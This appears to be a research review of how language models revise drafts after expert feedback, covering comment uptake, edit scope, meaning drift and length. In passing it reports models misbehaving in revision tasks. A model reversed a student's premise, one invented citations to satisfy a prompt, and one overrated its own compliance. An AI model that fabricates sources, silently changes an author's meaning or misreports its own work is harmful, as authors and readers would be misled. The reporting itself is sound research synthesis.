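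A model's size doesn't explain much of the variation. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did better overall than Qwen3 32B, which is four times as large. Llama's first drafts don't explain its lead either. When Llama and GLM-4 9B both revised GLM's drafts for exact length, Llama succeeded on 85.4% of them and GLM on 8.3%.

The researchers also gave models the same text with different target lengths and measured how many words each one added or removed. Qwen3 32B could cut too much when the text was too long and add too little when it was too short. For another Qwen model, the median change was zero words for every requested change between a ten-word cut and a twenty-word addition.

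Most failed runs repeated at least one complete draft exactly. This happened in 84.8% of failed exact-length runs, 78.7% of failed lexical runs and 90.2% of failed compositional runs. In each family, about half or more of the failed runs ended with the same draft three times in a row. On exact-length tasks, models that had often repeated themselves by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed in the next four, even after the researchers controlled for how far the draft still was from its target.

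Old drafts in the conversation might keep a model repeating itself. To test this, Jiang, Liu and colleagues took runs that had begun to repeat and deleted the earlier exchanges, leaving only the task, the current draft and its feedback. Llama 3.1 8B then produced new drafts 42 percentage points more often, but its final success rate rose by only 11 points, to 21.7%. GLM-4 9B gained 49 points in new drafts and 5 in success. On other tasks, deleting the history sometimes made repetition worse. Starting a fresh conversation may be worth trying when a model keeps returning the same text, but the new text will often be wrong too.

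The experiment shows that a model can fail to carry out a clear and correct instruction in its prompt. But its success rates don't measure how often models carry out expert comments, because counting words is an unusual skill that a solicitor's correction to a legal rule doesn't require.

### Wrong answers that survive correct comments

An earlier study, *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), looked for the same problem by having models answer questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer, along with a full solution where one existed, and wrote a comment. A filter removed the final answer from the comment, and the model being tested tried again, up to ten times.

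Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below what the researchers estimated a model would reach if it used all the feedback. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, even the best models stayed 15 to 25% below that estimate. On GPQA's science questions, the shortfall was 3 to 8%.

OpenAI's o4-mini classified, by cause, the questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had wrong after ten rounds of feedback. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them to resistance to clear and accurate feedback, depending on the test and on whether Claude had used extended reasoning. The share was 100% on AIME 2024, with and without extended reasoning, and on GPQA without it. Elsewhere, o4-mini attributed most of the remaining errors to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample.

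What the researchers call "resistance" has two possible causes. A model may disregard a comment, or it may lack the skill to follow it. Lack of skill seems the more likely cause on a task that required multiplication under unfamiliar rules, where no model exceeded 20%. Multiple-choice questions offer better evidence of disregard. A model could find the answer to a four-option question by eliminating each rejected option, yet models often returned to the same one or two options that had already been rejected.

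The researchers tested several possible causes and found support for none. Models that had been more confident in their first answers were no less likely to correct them. Familiar subjects and long chains of reasoning made no consistent difference. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so the questions themselves were not the cause. Generating 25 new answers and discarding any that the model had already tried raised accuracy, but not to the ceiling.

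### Editing the draft instead of commenting on it

A comment leaves the model to find the passage, interpret the request and make the change. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, tested a method in which the expert does most of this by hand. If the third step of a calculation gives 7 × 8 as 54, for instance, the expert proceeds as follows:

1. Change 54 to 56 in the model's own answer.
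2. Delete any later text that depends on the mistake.
3. Have the model continue from the corrected text, as if it had written 56 itself.

The wrong version disappears from the model's input. With ordinary comments, it stays in the conversation together with every later attempt.

Choi and colleagues compared the two methods on five tests of mathematics, science, programming and logic. In most of them, GPT-5-mini played the expert. It had the correct answer and wrote a comment that identified the earliest serious error and suggested a fix without revealing the answer. For in-place feedback, GPT-5-mini also made the edit. In a third condition, edited text in the chat, the model received text edited in the same way, but as a new message added to the old conversation. The table shows the percentage of questions each model had solved by the last turn.

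| Model and test | First answer | Comments | Edited text in the chat | In-place feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH-hard | 55.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MATH-hard | 49.2 | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GPQA | 10.3 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, GPQA | 5.6 | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |

In-place feedback did best in every comparison, but not always for the reason its designers emphasise. On GPQA, it raised Gemma's score by 26.2 points over ordinary comments, but 24.6 of those points came from receiving edited text, even with the old conversation still there. GPT-5-mini, a much stronger model, made the edits, so Gemma may have benefited mainly from that model's writing. On MATH-hard, Qwen gained nothing from edited text in the chat but 6.6 points from in-place feedback, so continuing from a clean answer does seem to have helped there.

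In-place feedback also uses fewer tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write and that providers charge for. The input stays about the same length and the model writes only what follows the edit, whereas with ordinary comments the input grows every turn and the model rewrites its whole answer each time.

The researchers could measure uptake and preservation directly in logic puzzles, because each puzzle is a grid with one correct value per cell. With ordinary comments, models kept over 90% of correct cells from one turn to the next, but they corrected a falling share of the cells that the feedback named and became worse at working out corrections that it didn't name. In-place feedback had higher uptake in later turns, though models sometimes overwrote the expert's correction when they came back to the same cell.

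Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged the simulated editor's edits appropriate in only 40.6% of cases on MATH-hard and 53.9% on the logic puzzles. In mathematics the editor often made only part of the correction or deleted too much, and in the puzzles it tended to leave in reasoning that depended on the mistake. Choi and colleagues suggest that real experts would edit better and gain more. That is plausible, but an expert would also have to spend time deciding what to delete, and the benchmarks don't account for that time.

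A study with people supports the method on a smaller scale. Fifteen researchers, each of whom had written at least one paper in English, corrected a model's summaries of papers they knew well, using comments, in-place editing and a free mixture of the two. They rated in-place editing above comments on all five questions, which covered satisfaction with the summary, uptake, preservation, improvements to parts they hadn't mentioned, and fatigue. The largest difference was in fatigue. With comments, participants had to reread a whole new summary each time, and they complained that the model undid changes they had already accepted.

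Participants rated the mixture of commenting and editing by hand highest on every question. They tended to restructure a summary with comments and then polish it by hand. Doctors also have to choose between instructing and editing when they correct a model's text. The participants knew which method they were using, and nobody else rated the summaries, so the study shows what they preferred but not whether the summaries were better. Most commercial providers don't let users make a model continue from an edited answer, which limits where experts could use the method.

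### Uptake of reviews and researchers' requests

Comments on a whole paper are harder to act on than corrections to arithmetic. In *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), one AI system reviewed machine-learning papers and another revised them in response. People then compared 22 of the revised papers with the originals, looking only at complaints that the AI reviewer had made about the original and not repeated about the revision. They set aside 56 complaints that rewording could not have settled, such as requests for new experiments. The revisions had addressed 81 of the remaining 174, or 47%.

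The reviewer had therefore stopped raising over half of these complaints even though the revision had not resolved them. At least when the reviewer is a model, no longer mentioning a fault is weak evidence that the fault is gone. The revisions probably resolved an even smaller share of all the comments, because the count excluded complaints that the reviewer repeated.

*KIWI* is older, but its comments came from fifteen people with experience in language-technology research. They made 1,260 requests for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to revise answers to research questions, and rated each revision. GPT-4 successfully followed 59% of its requests and Llama 2 followed 27%, though success depended heavily on what the researcher asked for.

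| Request | Successful, GPT-4 | Successful, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove something | 77% | 16% |
| Reorganise the answer | 74% | 34% |
| Shorten it | 63% | 23% |
| Add wording that the researcher supplied | 59% | 19% |
| Add related information | 57% | 34% |
| Clarify a point | 52% | 50% |
| Cover more of the literature | 40% | 12% |

GPT-4 did worst when it had to find material in several papers and work it into an existing answer. The search system that supplied the passages explains some of these failures. Xu and colleagues examined 20 unsuccessful requests for new information and found that the search had returned everything necessary in half of them and nothing relevant in 30%. Search played no part when the researcher had already written the sentence to be added, yet GPT-4 still failed to add it properly about four times in ten.

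The most common problem in revisions that the researchers marked down was a change nobody had requested, at 31%. In another 21% the model had ignored the request, and in 11% it had missed a condition such as length or position. When GPT-4 was asked, without examples to guide it, whether revisions had followed their instructions, it rated 75% of them successful and agreed with the researchers' ratings only 63% of the time, so asking a model of that generation whether it had made the change was little use. Today's models are far stronger, so these success rates are best read as a guide to which requests are hard.

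### How to word a comment

None of these studies compared different wordings of the same human comment, so the evidence on wording is indirect. It suggests that models are more likely to carry out comments that say where the problem is, what is wrong, what to change and what to keep.

The best-supported explanation is that models are more likely to carry out a comment if it states the wanted change. Choi and colleagues repeated their experiment with comments that identified the error but didn't suggest how to fix it. When these were given as ordinary comments in a chat, the percentage of questions solved by the last turn fell sharply.

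| Model and test | First answer | Error identified | Error identified and fix suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GPQA | 10.3 | 15.9 | 46.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, GPQA | 5.6 | 11.1 | 27.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MATH-hard | 49.2 | 67.0 | 82.8 |

These are small models, and a suggested fix gives them knowledge as well as direction. But a stronger model can also misread a comment that only states the fault. In one of Yen and colleagues' tasks, the model advised on part-time work and had to decline questions on other subjects. The feedback pointed out that it had answered a question about AI and painting when it should have declined. GPT-5.2 kept the answer and changed the part-time job it recommended, from painting at live events to painting pets. The model failed all five attempts. A comment telling it to delete the answer and decline the question would have been harder to misread.

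The critic also has to know what the text must achieve. On a set of specialist tasks, when the critic had seen the grading rubric, models went on to meet 73.8% of the requirements they had first failed. When the critic hadn't seen it, they met 36.8%, almost the same as when they answered again from scratch with no feedback (36.5%). An expert who knows that a contract must satisfy a particular regulator should therefore state the regulator's requirement in the comment.

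When a comment names the location, the model doesn't have to guess which passage the expert means, though the misplaced definition in *KIWI* shows that a model can miss even an explicit position. Saying what must stay is meant to prevent the unrequested changes that the researchers often complained about. In one *KIWI* session, a researcher asked the model to condense its answer, and the revision lost a point about how models learn from examples. The researcher then told the model to keep what it had and add the missing point, and the revision succeeded. One session proves little, and software can protect the text more firmly than a request can. *APRES* (2026) describes a system for revising research papers in which the model proposes local edits, because it tended to shorten papers drastically when it rewrote them whole.

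In the earlier invented example, the solicitor's comment about the wrong birthday identified the error and implied the correction, which is probably enough for a four-sentence draft. For a ten-page letter of advice with several birthdays and deadlines, a safer comment would be: "In the paragraph on time limits, 'sixteenth birthday' is wrong, because in England the three years run from the eighteenth. Change it to 'eighteenth', correct any deadline you calculated from it, and leave everything else as it is."

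## Does expert feedback keep the model from changing too much?

Expert feedback doesn't reliably keep a model from changing too much. It seems to moderate some changes when the request leaves the model free to rewrite anything, but it can prompt larger changes when the request is narrow. There is better evidence for an explicit limit, such as "leave everything else as it is", although this has a drawback when the draft is poor.

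### Measuring change

A revision can replace most of the words without altering the meaning, or reverse the meaning by altering one, so a single measure of change is not enough. Besides edit scope, researchers can measure edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. *When Models Edit Too Much* adjusts that count for length, then subtracts the distance to the smallest known repair:

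Excess change = distance from draft to revision − distance from draft to smallest repair

A score of zero means that the model changed no more than it had to. Researchers know the smallest repair when they planted the bug themselves, but prose rarely has a smallest repair.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares how often each word occurs in two texts. Let P(w) be word w's share of the draft and Q(w) its share of the revision. M is the average of the two:

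M(w) = ½ [P(w) + Q(w)]

JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log₂ [P(w) / M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂ [Q(w) / M(w)]

The result is 0 when every word makes up the same share of both texts and 1 when the texts have no words in common. For example, a draft might read "driverless cars are dangerous" and its revision "driverless cars are safe".

| Word | Draft, P | Revision, Q | Average, M |
|---|---|---|---|
| driverless | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
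| cars | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| are | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| dangerous | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| safe | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The three shared words add nothing because the logarithm of 1 is 0. "Dangerous" and "safe" each add ½ × ¼ × log₂ 2 = 1/8, so the divergence is 0.25. That is a low score for a revision that claims the opposite of the draft. "Autonomous vehicles pose risks" would score 1, although it means nearly the same as the draft.

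Embedding distance is meant to track changes in meaning more closely. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers that work like coordinates, and texts with similar content tend to have nearby coordinates. The distance between a draft and its revision shows roughly how much the content changed, and the direction shows whether different texts changed in the same way. But embeddings also reflect topic and style, so a large distance may be partly due to a more formal tone.

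A more direct method is to list the draft's claims and check what happened to each one. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a model to label each claim as kept, strengthened, weakened, limited to the tested settings, retracted or dropped. This would catch the change from "dangerous" to "safe", but it depends on the labeller's judgement. When the researchers tried two other models as labellers, the models' labels agreed less on which claims a revision had retracted.

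The amount of rewriting is a poor guide to what a text has lost. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, had small open models polish short messages written by people, then measured how well a classifier could still rank the messages by hostility. Qwen2.5-7B changed 25% of the tokens and kept 76% of the classifier's original agreement with human ratings. Translating the messages into German and back changed 21% of the tokens but kept 92% of the agreement. Both methods preserved the messages' topics almost perfectly, but the polishing model removed the swearing and repeated exclamation marks that showed how angry the writer was, whereas the translation software had no bias toward politeness.

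### Student essays and their experts' comments

Abdulhai and colleagues ran the closest test of whether expert comments restrain a model, using 86 student essays for and against self-driving cars. The experts' comments ranged from word choice to evidence and reasoning, and the students revised their essays in response before ChatGPT existed. The researchers gave the original essays to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with and without the comments, using five different instructions.

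| Label in the study | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| General | Revise the essay |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay, keeping to a similar word count |
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar |
| Completion | Finish the essay from its first paragraph |
| Expansion | Expand on the ideas with more detail and depth |

The students wrote the drafts themselves, so a revision could misrepresent a real person's opinion. A model's draft doesn't express a real person's opinion, but it may contain true statements that a revision can spoil.

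The best evidence that expert feedback restrains the models comes from emotional language, which Abdulhai and colleagues measured by counting words that a standard dictionary associates with particular emotions. The students' own revisions typically changed each category by less than 5%. In general revisions, the models raised positive words by 37–54%, words associated with trust by 17–53% and negative words by 24–38%. The shifts were even larger without the experts' comments. The researchers also conclude that the comments help reduce the models' tendency to make different essays alike.

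Even with the experts' comments, the models changed the essays a lot. In a plot of the embeddings, the students' revisions moved the essays short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them long distances in roughly the same direction, into a region where no student's essay lay. The students had received the same comments, so the comments did not require the essays to converge.

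Vocabulary changed heavily too. The students' revisions mostly had a divergence of 0.2 to 0.3 from their drafts. With comments, Claude's general revisions averaged 0.48, and many of GPT-5 mini's exceeded 0.7. Under the "minimal" instruction, the three models averaged between 0.57 and 0.62 with comments, and two of them averaged 0.59 and 0.60 without. The comments therefore made little difference to how much vocabulary the models replaced. (The plots label these averages "distance", which often means the square root of the divergence, so it is safer to compare them with each other than with the worked example above.)

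The results from the "minimal" condition are weaker evidence that the models ignored instructions than the label suggests. Abdulhai and colleagues describe this condition as making only necessary corrections, but their prompt was to rewrite the essay, with a limit only on its length. Claude replaced more vocabulary with this prompt than with the general one, which is unsurprising because this prompt used the word "rewrite" and the general one used "revise".

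Expert feedback did not consistently reduce the embedding shifts either. The figures below can be compared within a row but not between instructions, because the grammar figures come from a different embedding model.

| Instruction | Model | Shift without comments | Shift with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.033 |
| Grammar | GPT-5 mini | 0.013 | 0.042 |
| Minimal | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.347 | 0.312 |
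| Minimal | GPT-5 mini | 0.240 | 0.294 |
| Expansion | GPT-5 mini | 0.361 | 0.383 |

Comments reduced the shift in only one of these five comparisons. Under the grammar instruction, they roughly tripled it, probably because they covered evidence and argument as well as wording, which gave the model reasons to go beyond the narrow instruction.

In one published essay, a student argued against self-driving cars and mentioned that hackers would be interested in them. When GPT-5 mini revised the essay "for grammar", it explained what hackers might do to a car, then added that the cars would be unpredictable even without hackers. The student's own revision added the same two points, which suggests that the expert had asked for them. If so, the model's additions are uptake of the feedback, and it would be unfair to count them as distortion.

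The changes to the conclusion are harder to excuse. Both before and after revising, the student wrote that self-driving cars would do society more harm than good. GPT-5 mini limited that judgement to the near term and recommended further testing of the cars. Its "minimal" revision moved further from the student's view and ended with "serious trade-offs", including real benefits for some groups.

Another grammar revision, by Claude 3.5 Haiku, reversed the premise of the student's argument. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but still concluded that America was not ready. The swap would barely affect a word count, and nobody giving sensible feedback could have asked for it.

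The students are also an imperfect standard. A student's essay could make a short, individual move in the embedding plot whether the student ignored most of the expert's advice or followed it with few changes. Abdulhai and colleagues measured how far the essays moved, not how many comments each revision addressed. Some of the models' extra movement may therefore reflect changes the students should have made.

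A separate experiment suggests that drift depends on who does the rewriting. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to a model. People who used it mainly for information or advice, or not at all, wrote essays similar to those of people without access. Among people who had it generate much of the text, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than in the group without access. Participants chose how to use the model, so people with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

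Feedback might also change what kind of edits a model makes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that when models revised with feedback, a larger share of their improvements were to content and a smaller share to style. But they examined only drafts that the model had repaired with feedback and failed to repair without it, so this result was almost inevitable.

### Criticism that costs an author a claim

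A critique can also lead a model to retract claims it would otherwise have kept. Liao and colleagues took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. In one condition, models only polished the paragraphs. In another, each model first listed a paragraph's weaknesses as a peer reviewer would, then revised it to address them. The table gives the share of the original claims that the first revision retracted.

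| Model | After polishing | After addressing its own review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The models wrote these critiques themselves, so the result doesn't show how they respond to expert feedback, but an expert's doubts could have the same effect. Under the prompt, the model could not run new experiments or add results or analyses. If a reviewer says the evidence is too weak, a model under these restrictions can ignore the criticism and keep the claim, or weaken the claim. The GPT models often weakened claims, while Claude rarely did.

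The critique may not be the only cause of the retractions. In a related test, GPT-6 Astra retracted claims as often when prompted only for scientific accuracy as when prompted for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review. Two doctoral students also checked a selection of GPT-6 Astra's retractions against the full papers and found that most corrected an overstated claim or explanation. An author would still want to know about a retraction, even a correct one.

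### How broadly people and models edit

Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) measured edit scope directly in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They used keystroke records from an earlier experiment on 45 computer science papers, each with its original abstract and an AI-generated counterpart. People with relevant experience edited these abstracts by hand. The researchers divided the 869 recorded sessions into bursts of local editing.

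They scored the abstracts with about two dozen automatic measures, grouped into five dimensions:

- Agency is whether readers can tell who does what.
- Economy is whether the text avoids filler and dense strings of nouns.
- Structure is whether subjects, verbs and objects come early and close together.
- Coherence is whether sentences connect and introduce new information in a helpful order.
- Framing is where the text places its problem and main claim.

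These measures follow respectable advice on style, but they don't check whether a revised abstract is still true, so they can't detect meaning drift.

The human editors barely changed the differences between the two kinds of abstract. Before editing, the AI abstracts were stronger on agency by 0.45 standard deviations of the paired differences and on structure by 0.54, but weaker on coherence by 0.47. After editing, these gaps were 0.46, 0.41 and 0.39. Nobody had asked the editors to close the gaps, though Da Silva and colleagues treat the result as a failure. The editors were rewarded for abstracts that reviewers would accept, and the reviewers checked faithfulness to the original, so the editors had a good reason to edit lightly.

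Editors with at least a master's degree also changed their approach when they knew that an AI had written the abstract. Restructuring fell from 38% to 22% of their editing bursts, while substituting text rose from 23% to 41%. Disclosing the source of human-written abstracts had the opposite effect. Da Silva and colleagues attribute the difference to stigma against AI writing. An expert who knows that a model wrote a draft may be less willing to fix its larger problems.

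The researchers then had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 edit the same 90 abstracts. The unguided prompt explained what an abstract should contain. The rubric prompt added the five dimensions and their measures. The table gives the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, and asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Dimension | Human editors | Models, unguided | Models, rubric |
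|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.50* |
| Economy | 0.05 | 0.31* | 0.53* |
| Structure | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.37* |
| Coherence | 0.06 | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Framing | 0.03 | 0.22* | 0.17 |

The rubric improved individual sentences but not how they fitted together, even though it defined coherence and listed the measures for it. As with Lee and colleagues' checklists, the models had seen the scoring criteria, which inflates the rubric results.

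The averages hide a large difference between weak and strong abstracts. Da Silva and colleagues split the abstracts at the median on each dimension and tracked their percentile ranks when the models used the rubric.

| Dimension | Weaker half, before → after | Stronger half, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 25.7 → 60.2 | 74.9 → 71.3 |
| Economy | 24.4 → 42.5 | 74.0 → 78.8 |
| Structure | 25.8 → 45.3 | 75.9 → 73.3 |
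| Coherence | 25.2 → 35.7 | 73.8 → 59.9 |
| Framing | 33.0 → 50.1 | 76.0 → 64.0 |

Across the five dimensions, the weaker halves rose from the 27th percentile to the 47th on average. The stronger halves improved only on economy and lost 13.9 points on coherence. Some of these shifts would happen with almost any rewording, because an extreme score partly reflects chance features of the phrasing and tends to move towards the middle when the phrasing changes. This effect could explain the coherence results, where the weaker half's gain and the stronger half's loss nearly cancel out, but not the agency results, where the weaker half gained 34 points and the stronger half lost fewer than 4.

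The researchers compared edit scope by sampling 200 bursts of human editing and having the models improve the same text. In a third, "scoped" prompt, they also told the models to match the scope of the human's edits.

| Editor | Word | Phrase | Sentence or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 53% | 37% |
| Models, unguided | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Models, rubric | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Models, scoped | 1% | 46% | 53% |

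The rubric described good writing but did not narrow the models' edits. The explicit limit worked much better, though the models still made sentence-level changes more often than people did.

The limit also roughly halved the average gain for weak abstracts across the five dimensions, from 9.1 percentile points with the rubric to 4.5 with the scoped prompt. For strong abstracts, the two prompts did not differ significantly. Strong abstracts lost less coherence with the scoped prompt (2.8 points against 5.3), but that difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore provides clearer evidence that a narrow scope limits improvement in weak abstracts than that it protects strong ones.

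### When a narrow edit is better

The evidence that restraint can help is clearer for code. *When Models Edit Too Much* planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 working programs and asked models to fix them. In one case, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 when changing one line would have been enough. When the prompt also asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess change fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. The excess fell in all 50 combinations of model and setting, and the pass rate rose in 40.

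Narrow edits are also easier to check. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as turning "some streams" into "all streams". AI judges then decided whether the passage still meant the same thing, both when the rest was left untouched and when another model had reworded it. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when the rest was untouched and 60 of 77 when it was reworded. Qwen 3.8 27B went from 1 of 78 to 27 of 78. In one reworded passage, DeepSeek flagged the change from "often" to "always" as minor and approved the passage.

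Giving the judges a short checklist of changes to look for, covering certainty, frequency and scope, cut DeepSeek's wrong approvals to 1 of 78 and Qwen's to none. The test doesn't show how often people would miss such changes. But a person comparing two versions can see a one-word edit at a glance, whereas they have to check every sentence of a full rewrite.

Whether to limit a revision therefore depends on the sentences that the expert did not mention. Let p be the share of those sentences that contain a fault, r the chance that the model repairs a faulty sentence, and s the chance that it spoils a sound one. The expected gain from letting the model revise such a sentence is:

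p × r − (1 − p) × s

This is positive when p is greater than s / (r + s). For example, if a model repaired 60% of faulty sentences and spoiled 5% of sound ones (invented figures), letting it revise freely would improve the text overall once more than about 8% of the unmentioned sentences were faulty. If a newly spoiled sentence did five times as much harm as an old fault, perhaps because nobody would look for it, the threshold would rise to about 29%.

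In the code study, almost everything outside the planted bugs was right, so p was close to zero and limiting the changes helped. A weak abstract has problems throughout, so p is high and a narrow revision leaves most of them unfixed. The student essays are harder to classify, because a change that improves the prose may also replace the student's opinion, and only the student can judge how much that matters.

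How thoroughly the expert reviews the draft matters as much as how good the draft is. The solicitor in the earlier example had read all four sentences, so it was reasonable to leave the three without comments unchanged. If the same solicitor had skimmed a ten-page letter and corrected one date, an instruction to change nothing else would also preserve any errors the solicitor had missed.

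## What happens to length and hedging?

Expert feedback can keep a revision short, but the best evidence for this comes from an experiment that also gave the model a length limit. The effect on hedging is harder to establish. No published experiment seems to have measured length, hedging and rated quality together in revisions made with and without an expert's comments, though one measured two of the three. The remaining evidence comes from studies of editors, teachers and therapists, and of models polishing scientific prose. None of these studies had a model revise using an expert's comments.

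### An experiment on length and ratings

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 25 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, they had GPT-5 revise two replies, the top-rated one by a human and one by GPT-4o, in two ways. One revision followed comments from several people who had read the reply and named one thing to add or change. For the other, GPT-5 had to identify what was missing without any comments. The commenters worked in advice-giving jobs such as teaching, coaching, therapy and human resources, and the researchers admit that "experts" is a loose name for them. Another 49 people with similar jobs rated the revisions without knowing how GPT-5 had produced them.

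The human comments averaged 113 words. Guided revisions of these comments averaged 120 words, and unguided revisions averaged 317. GPT-4o's replies started at 191 words, but the researchers don't report how long the revised versions were, so the length results cover only drafts that people wrote.

The 200 words saved can't all be attributed to the experts' comments, because the two prompts differed in other ways. The guided prompt told GPT-5 to stay within 15% of the original length and to add no recommendation that the commenters hadn't requested. The unguided prompt also asked it to match the original length, but then listed up to seven things to include where relevant, such as an expression of empathy, a first step taking five minutes or less, a plan for setbacks and a way to track progress. This list was in effect a rubric, and GPT-5 satisfied it at the expense of the length. To isolate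 the effect of the comments, both prompts would need the same length rule and the same freedom to add material.

Raters generally preferred the revisions GPT-5 made without expert guidance, whichever reply it started from. When they ranked the four revisions overall, the unguided revision of the human comment came first and the guided revision of the same comment came last. When they ranked the advice by its likely benefit over several months, the unguided revision of GPT-4o's reply came first, its guided revision second, and the guided human comment last again. The guided revisions did have some advantages. Raters judged them less likely to sacrifice objective advice to please the reader, and were least likely to mistake the guided human comments for AI writing.

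Kumar and colleagues suggest that the experts' comments may have added hedges or constraints that didn't improve the ratings, but they didn't count hedges. They have released their data, so someone could count them without running a new experiment.

### Why comments add words

Most comments are about something missing or wrong, and the easiest way to satisfy them is to add a sentence. The guided prompt in the Reddit experiment taught GPT-5 to do this. In one of its examples, the recommended response to a complaint about harsh tone was to add a friendly opening sentence and leave the rest intact, although softening the harsh words would have addressed the complaint more directly. In another, the response to a request for a concrete step was to append a short sentence.

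Telling a model to make minimal edits doesn't necessarily limit length. The model can leave the existing wording alone and still add sentences. If it answers each of five comments with a 20-word sentence, a 200-word draft grows by half. The instruction may even encourage growth, since cutting or merging sentences changes more of the original than inserting new ones.

The wording of the question put to the experts matters too. Kumar and colleagues asked them what the adviser should "add or change". Experts could still say the reply was too long, but they weren't explicitly asked what to cut.

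Additions can also go beyond the evidence. In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) describe a system for writing scientific papers with a model under human supervision. In one test, they asked two OpenAI models to review the literature on six topics and include at least one citation for each topic. They supplied four real papers, but two of the topics had no support in any of them. GPT-4o mini wrote confident prose without citations on both unsupported topics. GPT-5.2 tried harder to meet the requirement, but 34 of its 135 distinct citations were invented or attributed to the wrong authors or year.

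The researchers then restricted the models to the supplied papers and told them to mark any gap with a placeholder. Neither model fabricated a citation under these rules, and together they marked 88 of the 90 gaps. Here the prompt created the pressure to cover every topic, but an expert's comment such as "say something about costs too" creates the same pressure. Such a comment is safer if it also tells the model what to do when it has nothing reliable to say about costs.

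### Why experts often cut

Models tend to propose additions when they make their own suggestions. In *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents*, Gooding, Lopez-Rivilla and Grefenstette (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro how to improve 22 documents, ranging from business memos to fiction. Skilled human editors made 250 suggestions for five of the same documents. The most common verbs in the models' suggestions included "add", "include" and "explain", while the editors more often used "remove", "change", "rewrite" and "replace".

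For a guide to planning food for a backpacking trip, GPT-4o suggested offering portion-control tips for groups and recommending vitamins or supplements, while one editor suggested condensing two paragraphs under a new heading. But an editor also wanted to add a title to the first section. The researchers had filtered the models' suggestions to make them more varied, so the verb counts don't show what a model would suggest first.

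In another test, the models carried out their own suggestions in batches of five, for ten rounds. Claude made the requested changes most accurately but inserted much more text than the others. On a five-point scale, people rated Claude's revised documents 0.58 points below Gemini's and 0.21 below GPT-4o's. Gooding and colleagues conclude that heavy insertion lowers ratings even when the model follows the suggestion.

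That seems to contradict the Reddit experiment, in which the longer revisions won. The starting texts may explain the difference. A 113-word comment on someone's problem can benefit from more detail, whereas fifty successive changes to a finished document can obscure its main point. All three models are now old, and newer ones may suggest cuts more readily.

Teachers also tend to shorten what a model writes. Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, analysed 1,349 feedback messages that models had drafted on students' short answers. The 117 teachers could send each message as it was, edit it or rewrite it. Their changes went directly to the student, not back to the model.

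Teachers sent 77.8% of the messages unedited. About half of the teachers never edited anything, while the most active tenth changed roughly two-thirds or more of their messages. Teachers may have left so many messages unedited because they were satisfied, or because they were busy.

| Messages | Average length of AI draft | Average length sent |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43.2 words | 41.6 words |
| Edited by the teacher | 48.4 words | 41.0 words |

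Teachers were more likely to edit longer messages, and they cut them by about 15%, close to the average length of the messages they accepted unchanged (about 42 words). Perhaps the teachers had a rough idea of how much a student would read.

The edited messages seem to have kept most of the original content, with an average embedding similarity of 0.88 (1 means identical), though this measure mainly reflects topic. When Borchers and colleagues classified the messages by type, they found that teachers had often reduced an explanation to a simple correction. A student would still learn that an answer was wrong, and perhaps what the right one was, but not always why. The researchers did not test whether students learned more from the shorter messages, so the cuts reflect teachers' preferences and may not have helped students.

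In the earlier study of researchers' requests, GPT-4 was better at cutting material than at covering more of the literature. Reaching an exact length is harder than shortening a text, partly because models lose track of how much they have written. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three small open models estimate the lengths of their own summaries, and the errors grew as the summaries got longer.

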